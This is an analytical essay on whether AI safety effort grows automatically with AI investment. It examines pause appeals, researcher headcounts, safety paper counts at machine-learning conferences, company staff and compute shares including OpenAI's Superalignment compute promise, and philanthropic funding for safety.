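Suppose AI investment quadruples while safety resources double from 100 to 200 units, which gives a fitted elasticity of 0.5. If 60 of the new units came from donors who would have kept their money had they trusted the trend, then only the growth to 140 units was automatic, and the automatic elasticity is about 0.24. If a forecaster treats the 0.5 as automatic and persuades those donors, they will keep their money and safety resources will grow less than forecast.

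Some of the growth in safety effort inside companies was also deliberate. Anthropic says it wrote its 2023 policy partly to force itself to treat safeguards as a condition of launching new models. It says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

Outside pressure may also work. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. The companies had shown little or no interest in taking part at first, but five of the nine answered the latest survey. Tegmark has an obvious interest in saying the survey has influence, and answering it takes a company very little effort.

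These founders and donors may not deserve all the credit. If one of them hadn't acted, someone else might have, especially once the problem was easier to see. Data on who paid for the field's growth can narrow estimates of how much they mattered but can't settle the question. Deliberate gains can also be reversed, as when OpenAI dissolved a dedicated safety team in 2024.

### Calls to slow down together

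In 2026 many people inside the industry said they wanted a way to slow AI development. Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, staff of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,324 a few days later according to the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

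The signers warned that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. They didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option to pause, not a pause itself.

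In September, Amodei went further, writing that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies must slow capability progress so that prevention has time to keep up. He proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access to each frontier company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then a global agreement. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first step. In November, he added an outline for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

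These appeals fit the racing model well, because the signers describe a situation in which everyone might prefer to go slower but no one wants to go first. Signing them also takes little commitment. The Future of Life Institute noted that the companies' earlier calls for a pause would take effect only if well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. The companies hadn't defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

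In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. A leader might gain from a slowdown that preserved its lead, so the proposal isn't necessarily a sacrifice.

Optimists can reply that they predicted all this. Christiano had expected stronger evidence of danger to lead more people to act, and it did. Amodei thought in 2023 that slowing down made little sense, but he changed his mind as models became more capable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said it forced the company to pause its own model training.

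Governments responded too. In February, Anthropic said effective government engagement on AI safety was "not something that is happening organically as AI becomes more capable". But in April the company revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and the Trump administration began to act as a gatekeeper for new models. By November, Amodei could point to a White House accord that supported steps similar to his plan for outside evaluators.

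Concern has clearly risen with capability, as the reply argues, but the reply makes a weaker case that resources have. Most of the signers' request concerns the speed of AI development, and they would have less reason to want a way to slow it if they expected safety work to keep up anyway.

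## How fast the number of safety researchers and papers has grown

By the best-known count, the number of people working full time on AI safety nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025. Over the same period, the number of safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences rose more than fifteenfold. Weaknesses in the two counts explain part of the difference in growth, but much of it probably comes from researchers who write safety papers without belonging to an AI safety organisation. These researchers are very important to the argument about automatic growth.

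### Counting people

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) listed 67 active organisations that do technical safety research and nearly 50 that do policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made what he called an intuitive guess at its number of full-time equivalent staff (FTEs) working on safety. His total for September 2025 was about 1,100 FTEs, of which about 600 were technical. In an earlier count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, he had put the field at about 400 in 2022, of which 300 were technical.

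If the two counts are comparable, technical staff doubled in three years, which is growth of about 26% a year. The whole field grew faster, by about 40% a year, because non-technical staff rose from 100 to 500. But the curve McAleese fitted to technical staff from 2010 to 2025 rises by only 21% a year.

The curve is lower partly because it includes the slow years before 2020. McAleese also assigned each organisation its 2025 staff for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, is counted as having 30 safety researchers that year. This makes the early field look too big and its growth too slow. A commenter who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were then researching existential risk from AI, and McAleese agreed that his own figure of about 50 was too high. Reaching 600 in ten years requires growth of 28% a year from 50, or 35% from 30.

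Comparing the 2022 and 2025 counts has the opposite fault of overstating growth, because McAleese found more organisations the second time. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 680 FTEs on the 2025 list, but the 2022 count had only 400 for the whole field. Some of these organisations grew in between, but the definition of safety work also seems to have widened. In 2022 a commenter told McAleese that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, had well under ten safety-focused researchers. McAleese put the number at 20 in 2025.

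The 2025 list can also give a growth rate by itself, if we assume that no organisation changed size after 2022 and that all growth came from new ones:

| Method | Technical staff, growth per year | Whole field, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 count against 2025 count | 26% | 40% |
| 2025 list alone, no organisation changing size | 16% | 17% |
| Curve fitted to 2010–2025 | 21% | no single curve |

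The figure in the second row is almost certainly too low, since Anthropic's safety team, for example, has grown since 2022. The 40% in the first row is probably too high. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* compares a few dozen people in 2017 with over a thousand in 2025. That is growth of more than 50% a year, but the comparison combines McAleese's count with someone else's much earlier estimate.

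Critics have mostly objected that the count leaves people out. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that McAleese had counted only the staff of organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which excludes many academics who work on safety without using the label. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of a language-model researcher who spends half the week on new alignment methods but isn't counted. The critic also thought the list undercounted staff at the labelled organisations, since his own centre had about 18 technical FTEs, not 10.

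Chinese groups are also mostly missing. The technical list has only one, at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. But *AI safety*, a data page from the Emerging Technology Observatory, shows that 12% of English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024 had authors at Chinese organisations, and that their yearly output more than quadrupled over that period.

Company staff are the hardest to count from outside. McAleese counted 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. He included only teams working full time on safety and said he might be underestimating them. Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on AI's safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which could be several times McAleese's total of 85.

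Some errors are overcounts. A member of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps only a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs worked on risks from very advanced AI. But the undercounting is probably larger. One commenter noticed that McAleese's revisions had always raised his figures for past years, and calculated from this that the true number of technical researchers might be 50–100% higher than the latest count. McAleese thought this was a good observation, but said some of the increase came from his change of method.

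According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 former students of BlueDot Impact, a small organisation that runs AI safety courses, now have full-time AI safety roles. This also suggests undercounting. Unless almost everyone in the field has taken a BlueDot course, either the field is much bigger than 1,100 people or BlueDot counts jobs that McAleese would not.

If McAleese missed a constant share of the field, such as half, his growth rate would still be accurate. It would be too low if the part he missed grew faster than the part he counted.

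Nobody appears to have repeated the headcount in 2026. Two organisations that train newcomers expected about 2,000 people to complete research fellowships during the year, more than McAleese's 2025 count of the entire field, but completing a fellowship doesn't necessarily lead to a job in the field.

It is also unclear whether safety's share of staff has fallen. A commenter on McAleese's post estimated from a chart that the number of researchers working to make AI more capable has grown by 30–40% a year. If that is right, technical safety staff have grown more slowly than those researchers at every rate in the table, and the safety field as a whole has kept pace only on the highest estimate. 80,000 Hours likewise thinks the AI industry is growing faster than the safety field in both staff and funding.

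### Counting papers

The papers suggest a very different trend. A 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences, accepted from 2019 onwards:

| Year | Safety share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
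| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

From 2022 to 2025, the number of safety papers grew by about 150% a year, while the number of all accepted papers grew by 35%. Using all accepted papers in place of investment in the earlier formula gives an elasticity of about 3. The conferences accepted 20–30% of submissions throughout, so easier acceptance can't explain the rise.

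The 2026 row leaves out NeurIPS, the largest of the three conferences. Adding it will raise the number of safety papers but probably won't change their share much, since the share has been similar at all three. If NeurIPS accepts about as many papers as in 2025, with the same share on safety, the total for the year will be about 1,400 safety papers.

There were too many papers for a person to read, so a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and sorted the papers into four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. "Safety" here means work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems. The compilers revised their instructions to the model several times and published its reasoning for every paper, but they concede that the boundary between safety and the other classes is unclear. For example, a paper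 on why chatbots invent facts could reasonably count as either safety or reliability.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found almost the same trend. They classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that the share about safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they used nearly the same four classes and a model from the same DeepSeek family, and their ten conferences include the three in the other count.

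They did test the labels against those of a model from a different family. The two sets matched in 98% of cases on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all, but in only 85% on whether safety or ethics was a main concern of the paper or a side note. Because most papers pass this second step, 85% is only moderately better than chance. Leaving the step out raises the share by 1.5 to 2 percentage points but doesn't change the shape of the curve, so the growth in the share is more certain than its level.

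Research can also move into the safety category without changing its purpose. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, protecting an image classifier from doctored pictures counts as reliability, but protecting a language model from malicious prompts counts as safety. A university group that switched from images to language models in 2023 would have started producing "safety papers" while doing much the same work. Studies of how models work inside, the largest topic in both counts, also qualify as safety if they give general insight, even when the researchers were only curious. I don't know of any estimate of how much of the growth comes from such switching.

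Older counts with a broader definition show much less change in the share. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) trained a classifier on articles that analysts had labelled. ETO counts research on robustness, explanation and bias as safety, including work on image classifiers. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, with growth of 315%. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* covered 2018 to 2023 and reported about 45,000 articles, with growth of 312%, or about 33% a year. Safety made up about 2% of all AI research in both periods, so by this definition it had roughly kept pace with AI research as a whole.

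Growth of 33% a year was not unusual. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), the number of papers at five leading AI conferences rose tenfold from 2014 to 2024, or 26% a year.

Papers are also a poor measure of effort. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a post by a former quantitative trader, describes a database of nearly 4,000 safety papers. The trader came to think that most weren't substantive, because academics write papers to get citations and jobs, and language models offer an almost endless supply of publishable puzzles. This is a newcomer's judgement, and the database includes many papers that no leading conference had accepted. But if the judgement is even partly right, useful work has grown much less than the fifteenfold rise in papers suggests.

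Not everyone who wrote these papers is a safety researcher in McAleese's sense. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 9,634 people whose papers on safety or ethics were all on the safety side. Only 1,233 of them had written more than one such paper. A doctoral student who spent a few months on a single safety paper is among the 9,634 but would add very little to a count of FTEs. Roytburg and Miller also define safety more broadly than Silva and Oduro do.

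### What caused the growth

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the safety share jumped in 2024. That delay is about what one would expect, because researchers submit papers to these conferences half a year or more in advance. The ICLR 2023 deadline passed before ChatGPT's release, and the ICML 2023 deadline came only about two months after it. The first full year of conference papers written after the release was 2024. ETO's count, which isn't limited to conferences, already shows an especially big jump in 2023.

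The share was rising before ChatGPT, but more slowly. If it had kept growing at its 2019–2022 rate, it would have reached about 4% in 2026, or a little under 2% if the trend is measured from 2020 instead. So roughly half to four-fifths of the actual 8.3% is growth beyond the earlier trend. This estimate is rough because the trend is based on a few dozen papers a year.

This extra growth coincided with a rapid increase in language-model research generally. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found that language models went from almost nothing to the largest topic at AI conferences within three years, overtaking reinforcement learning during 2024. Safety research may have grown even faster than the language-model research it depended on. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts growth in language-model articles at 886% from 2019 to 2024, or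 nearly tenfold, while safety papers at the three conferences rose from 9 to 370. But the two figures cover different publications, and growth from a base of only nine papers can easily look dramatic.

After ChatGPT's release, research on AI safety grew faster than research on AI ethics. In Silva and Oduro's data, ethics papers stayed at 5–7% of the total from 2020 to 2025, and safety papers overtook them in 2025. This fits the idea that researchers drift towards problems they can see, because before 2022 ethics researchers already had widely used systems to study, while safety researchers had far fewer.

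Timing alone can't separate ChatGPT's effect from the effects of other events in 2023, such as the release of GPT-4, the public warnings about extinction and the creation of the first government safety institutes. Some of these events added staff directly. On McAleese's lists, three government offices founded in Britain, the European Union and the United States in 2023 and 2024 together have about 135 full-time-equivalent staff, or nearly a fifth of the field's growth since 2022.

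The 2026 conference count also searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and used a language model to check every match. It found a link to the dedicated safety field in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that could be retrieved. Papers with a link therefore grew 30-fold, while papers with no visible link grew from 4 to 804 and made up about 85% of the total increase.

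That is the best evidence so far that safety research can grow without much help from people deliberately trying to expand it. Most of the new papers seem to come from ordinary university and company researchers with ordinary funding. ETO's list of the most productive institutions supports this, with Carnegie Mellon, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences at the top. In 2019 Adam Gleave predicted that hundreds of times more people would naturally work on safety as advanced AI came closer, and the number of papers has since grown about a hundredfold.

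The compilers estimate that their search missed about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for this would raise the linked share in 2026 only from 16% to about 17%. A more serious problem is that the presence or absence of a link doesn't reliably show whether growth was deliberate or automatic. The tracked organisations include Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose researchers appear on 107, 74 and 51 of the papers. A company may write a safety paper because its customers want a more reliable product, which is a clear case of automatic growth.

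Conversely, a paper with no link may owe a lot to deliberate effort. Its author may have read a free course, used a test that a safety group published, or picked the topic because earlier grants had made it respectable. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, compared with 10 for the next most frequently acknowledged philanthropic funder. The acknowledgements don't show how many other papers build on those 120.

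The dedicated field also grew quickly. Papers with a link to it rose from about 0.2% of all accepted papers in 2019 to 1.3% in 2026, a nearly sevenfold increase that excludes safety papers from outside the field. Much of the field's work never reaches these conferences because it appears as blog posts, reports and preprints.

80,000 Hours argues that safety would have grown much less without active fieldbuilding, meaning recruiting and training people for the field. It does this work itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its main evidence is a Coefficient Giving survey in which over 60% of several hundred respondents named a specific fieldbuilding project as one of the most important influences on their career choice. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a post by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, explains that the grantmaker's team ran two such surveys, in 2020 and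 2023, partly to evaluate its own grants.

The respondents already worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included staff of AI companies and safety organisations, and promising people early in their careers. A professor who took up jailbreaks in 2024 because the topic was getting popular would probably not have been surveyed. People may also credit a course or conference with a decision they would have made a year later anyway.

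The survey and the acknowledgements therefore cover mostly different people. Deliberate effort probably explains much of the growth in McAleese's headcount, since charitable funders and training programmes built many of the organisations he lists. General interest in language models probably explains more of the growth in papers. But both explanations can apply to the same person. A student who takes a BlueDot course and then writes a safety paper on an ordinary university stipend appears as a fieldbuilding success in BlueDot's records but as an outsider in the conference data.

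## What share of AI companies' staff and compute goes to safety

No leading AI company appears to publish a safety budget. Outsiders have instead estimated the share of staff, publications or computing power that goes to safety, drawing on public web pages, surveys and anonymous insiders. Most estimates for staff and computing power are in the low single digits of percent, but they can change several-fold depending on what counts as safety work. Few of these estimates track the same company over time with the same method, which would be necessary to test whether safety resources grow automatically.

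### Staff

The broadest staff count comes from Parmy Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column. Olson found about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary on a news-curation site. The four companies employed more than 11,000 people, so about 3.4% of their staff worked full time on safety.

The companies differ a lot. About 200 of the 373 worked at OpenAI and only two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. The Future of Life Institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

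Mentat points out that the count leaves "safety" undefined. It could include research on aligning models, attacking them to find weaknesses, dealing with abusive users, or writing policy. McAleese's narrower count from September 2025, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, shows how much the definition matters. He counted 15 safety staff at OpenAI and 70 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Olson's figures are about 13 times and 2.4 times as high, respectively. Six months of hiring can't plausibly explain why OpenAI has the smallest safety staff of the three in McAleese's count and the largest in Olson's. Dividing McAleese's total of 85 by the same 11,000 employees gives a safety share of 0.8%.

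Safety's share of staff also depends on which employees are counted. The 11,000 employees include people in sales, law and recruiting, who don't directly make models safer or more capable. If only a quarter of them did research, and all 373 safety staff were in that quarter, safety would make up about 14% of research staff.

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that within a year, sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research of all kinds made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, and the paper gave no separate figure for safety. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings, only about 50 of them in research. Openings are a poor guide to existing staff, though, because one posting can lead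 to ten hires or none.

This kind of hiring can lower the safety share without anyone moving from safety to capabilities. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, including 400 researchers, 80 of whom work on safety. Safety is then 4% of all staff and 20% of research staff. If the company hires 2,000 salespeople, safety falls to 2% of all staff but stays at 20% of research staff. The share of research staff is the better measure of whether capability research is growing faster than safety research. The share of all staff still matters somewhat, because more customers mean more attempts at misuse.

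OpenAI reportedly planned to nearly double its headcount in 2026. To keep the safety share that Olson found, it would have to increase its safety staff from about 200 to nearly 400 in a year.

The companies could clear up much of this by publishing their own figures. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked them roughly how many full-time-equivalent technical staff worked on each of their safety teams. It told them to count each person once and to distinguish product safety from forward-looking research. OpenAI named two team leaders and eight subteams and projects, but gave no staff numbers. Anthropic listed teams for alignment science, interpretability (the study of how models work inside), red-teaming and safeguards, also without numbers, and Meta gave a similar answer. The Chinese developer Z.ai answered "10+" for its Safety Center and described all of the centre's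 work as product safety.

A company may not want to help rivals recruit its staff, so leaving out the numbers is only weak evidence that its safety teams are small. But without a number for 2026, nobody can calculate a trend, whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta answered in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 surveys. The survey published in the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) had a section on safety practices and teams, and *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five companies took part in the December round.

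### Published research

Publications give some evidence of trends. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers from Google DeepMind since 2023. Finke used a language model to classify each publication, by its title, as safety, capabilities or something else. In the curves Finke fitted to the results, safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic.

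The fall surprised Finke, who concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from around 2023. But Anthropic may not be doing proportionately less safety work. Finke suggested that the people building products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, might just be publishing more than before. When Finke posted the study on a discussion forum, a reader pointed out that it had missed a separate alignment blog, the only place where many of Anthropic's safety posts appear. Finke agreed that the study needed a second version.

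The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so two or three extra safety posts can greatly change its share for that year. The confidence intervals for the three companies overlap or nearly do. A short blog post also counts as much as a paper that took a large team a year.

Another reader made the more basic objection that companies rarely publish research that improves their best models but often publish safety work, especially when it is commercially useful. Suppose a company finishes 100 safety projects and 900 capability projects. If it publishes half of the safety projects and a tenth of the capability projects, safety makes up 36% of its published projects but only 10% of all its projects. If the company then becomes more secretive and publishes only a twentieth of its capability projects, the published safety share rises to 53%, even though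 the work itself hasn't changed.

Finke had assumed that successful results would come out after about six months. The reader disagreed and said that only unpublished company data could answer the question. I find the reader's objection convincing about the level of the share. Growing secrecy about capabilities could also explain part of the rise at OpenAI, but not the fall at Anthropic, because it would increase safety's share of published research.

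Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers safety's share of its publications. Safety researchers there also told Finke that they found it harder to get resources or permission to publish.

### Computing power

OpenAI made the clearest public promise about computing power. *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to this problem, in addition to its work on the safety of existing models such as ChatGPT.

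The words "secured to date" tie the promise to a fixed amount of computing power, so its share shrinks as the company grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at the end of 2023. Twenty per cent of that is 20,600. If OpenAI had set aside exactly that much each year, the share would have fallen as follows:

| End of year | OpenAI's computing power, in H100 equivalents | Share represented by 20,600 |
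|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 20% |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 5.3% |
| 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1.2% |

Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is uncertain, so the last figure could be from about 0.9% to 1.6%. OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 computing power to serve customers, so 20,600 H100 equivalents would have been about 2.4% of what it used for research and training. To keep the share at 20% of the total, OpenAI would have needed to set aside almost 350,000, or 17 times as much. In the earlier formula, a promise of a fixed amount has an elasticity of zero.

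The starting figure is approximate. OpenAI made the promise in July, when it was probably using fewer chips than in December, but "secured" may have included chips it had ordered and not yet received.

Even the people meant to benefit from OpenAI's promise didn't know exactly what it meant. A source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said the company never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the total in the last year. If it meant 5% a year, the team would have had about 5,000 H100 equivalents at a time, or 0.3% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025.

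According to half a dozen sources, the team never got close to the promised amount of compute, however the promise is interpreted. It received a much smaller allocation in a budget that the company revised every quarter, and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The team published an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which was down to about 25 people, less than a year after announcing it.

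The business newsletter Tech Brew reported in 2026 that a New Yorker investigation put the team's actual share of compute at about 1–2%, and that this compute was on OpenAI's oldest hardware. This is the only specific figure for what the team received.

OpenAI could argue that its promise covered all work on the problem, not just one team's, since the announcement said it expected many teams to contribute. It didn't respond when Kahn asked for comment. Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, so readers can't judge their motives. Leike's public complaint supports their main point, though, and the team probably wouldn't have kept asking for chips if it already had enough.

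The case counts against the idea that extra computing power automatically reaches safety researchers. OpenAI's supply was growing very quickly, and the team had a public promise and the support of Sutskever, one of the company's founders. His influence may have mattered more than the promise. Five of Kahn's sources said chips became harder for the team to get after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. The evidence covers only one team during a leadership crisis, and it doesn't show how OpenAI divides its computing power today.

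### Company accounts

Published accounts are of little help in estimating what share of spending goes to safety. Epoch AI broke down spending at Anthropic and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, both of which had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. It divided costs into computing for research and development, other computing, staff and everything else, with no category for safety. For Anthropic, it relied on press reports and couldn't separate staff from other costs.

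The breakdown does allow a rough conversion from a share of staff to a share of spending. Anthropic's expenses for 2025 came to about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research computing, $2.7 billion for serving customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. If 3.4% of its employees worked on safety and earned the company average, they would have cost about $100 million, or 1% of all spending, even if the entire $2.9 billion went to staff. If they also used 3.4% of the research computing, the total would rise to about 2.5%, and if they used 10%, to more than 5%. So most of the uncertainty about safety's share of spending comes from its share of research computing, which outsiders know least about.

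Mowshowitz's ten main points from Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus include $131 billion of cash in hand and commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, but no figure for safety spending. Anthropic states a public benefit purpose on the cover, but this doesn't commit the company to spending any particular amount on safety.

A separate line for safety spending in a company's accounts would be useful mainly if the company also published how it decides what counts as safety. Two companies using different rules could do identical work and report very different totals.

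### Work that makes models both safer and more useful

It is hard to write a rule for what counts as safety work because much of the work serves both safety and commercial purposes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. The Future of Life Institute listed this method as an example of product safety in its survey, and OpenAI described it in 2023 as one of its current techniques for aligning AI. The method also helps turn a raw language model into a chatbot that people will pay for.

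In a hypothetical company with 100 technical staff, three people study whether models could deceive their developers, seven build filters against dangerous requests, and ten train models to follow instructions. The safety share is 3% if only the first group counts, 10% if the first two count, and 20% if all three do. Each answer is defensible. One commenter on Finke's study thought that no company's safety work could prevent extinction, which would make the share zero regardless of the number of staff.

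OpenAI's leaders have presented the overlap between safety and capabilities work as a strength. After the Superalignment team broke up, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI needed "harmony of safety and capabilities", as Kahn reported. If the two are in fact linked, developing each new model involves some safety work. But outsiders then can't tell whether a company has built safety into all its work or has just stopped funding it separately.

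A possible solution is to count only what a company spends on safety beyond what it would have spent anyway to make a good product. This would suit a regulator who wants to know how much profit a company gives up for safety. But it would be a bad way to measure automatic growth, because it leaves out the safety work that companies do for commercial reasons, which is the work optimists expect to grow.

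Some of this work may grow in proportion to the business. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it uses one of its most capable types of reasoning model to check the actions of all its standard internal coding agents and alert staff when an agent may be going against its user's wishes or breaking company rules. If these checks always took one unit of computing for every 20 that the agents used, a tenfold increase in agent use would increase the computing for checks tenfold, an elasticity of 1, without anyone asking for a larger safety budget. OpenAI gave no figure for how much computing the checks actually use. Many companies would also want such a system for ordinary security reasons, so perhaps not all of it should count as safety.

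Whether the safety share rises or falls can depend on who counts as safety staff. Suppose a company grows from 1,000 to 8,000 employees, while its product safety staff grow from 20 to 400 and its forward-looking safety researchers from 20 to 40. The safety share rises from 4% to 5.5% if both groups count, but falls from 2% to 0.5% if only the researchers do.

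## Philanthropic and government money for safety

Money from outside the AI companies is easier to count than their own safety spending, because foundations and governments announce many of their grants and budgets. A tally of the main philanthropic funders, compiled in mid-2026, had giving to AI safety on course to triple within a year:

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
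|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Six smaller funders | 29 | 50 |
| Total | 554 | 1,780 |

Coefficient Giving mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longview advises other rich donors, Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, and the investor Jaan Tallinn pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

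The totals include some dollars twice. For example, Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, one of the six smaller funders, which now makes its own small grants. But three of those six probably account for most of the double counting, and leaving them out would lower the 2026 total by only $30 million.

A bigger problem is that the figures are partly guesswork. Coefficient's $400 million for 2025 includes only the grants it has published. Longview's $350 million is based on the assumption that the second half of 2026 will match the first, so one unusually large gift in the spring would be counted twice. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is extrapolated from $130 million of grants.

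A separate estimate puts giving to AI safety nonprofits at about $1.6 billion in 2026, close to the tally's total, but with growth of only about 60% a year. That implies about $1 billion in 2025, nearly twice what the tally found. Coefficient's unpublished grants could explain much of the difference. At 60% a year, giving would grow slightly more slowly than the large cloud companies' capital spending; if it tripled, it would grow much faster. By either estimate, the giving expected in 2026 is less than a fifth of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter alone.

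### Fortunes that rise with the industry

Until recently, most of this money had little to do with the success of AI companies. Moskovitz got rich from Facebook. Vitalik Buterin, who gave $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, made his fortune in cryptocurrency. Coefficient's recent growth came from a deliberate decision to hire more staff. Its technical safety team tripled over about a year, and the team's grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to $140 million in 2025. The foundation already had the money but had lacked the staff to give it away.

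Anthropic's rise could produce a more automatic source of funds. The company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued those pledges at $37.8 billion in total, based on the company's value in February 2026. By October they were worth nearly $80 billion (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). At the price of Anthropic's public offering in November, they were worth $112 billion, nearly three times the February figure, though no founder had pledged more.

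The founders can still change their minds about the pledges, which Anthropic's prospectus describes as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). They haven't decided on amounts, dates or recipients, and they may have to wait up to a year after the offering to sell some of their shares.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme to pledge shares to charity, in which the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each one pledged by newer staff. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion, to which the company would add another $53 billion at a price of $95 a share. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so this money can account for little of the growth in the table.

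Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which was worth about $74 billion soon after the offering. The board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by 50% from a baseline, reportedly the offering price. If the share price rose by half and the board added the 2%, the fund would own 7% of a company worth 1.5 times as much. The fund would then be worth 2.1 times as much as before, an elasticity of about 1.8.

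But not all charitable money funds safety. Canelakes lists $440 million of other gifts and commitments by Anthropic. They include $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. Only the remaining $40 million, for a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards, clearly counts as a safety resource.

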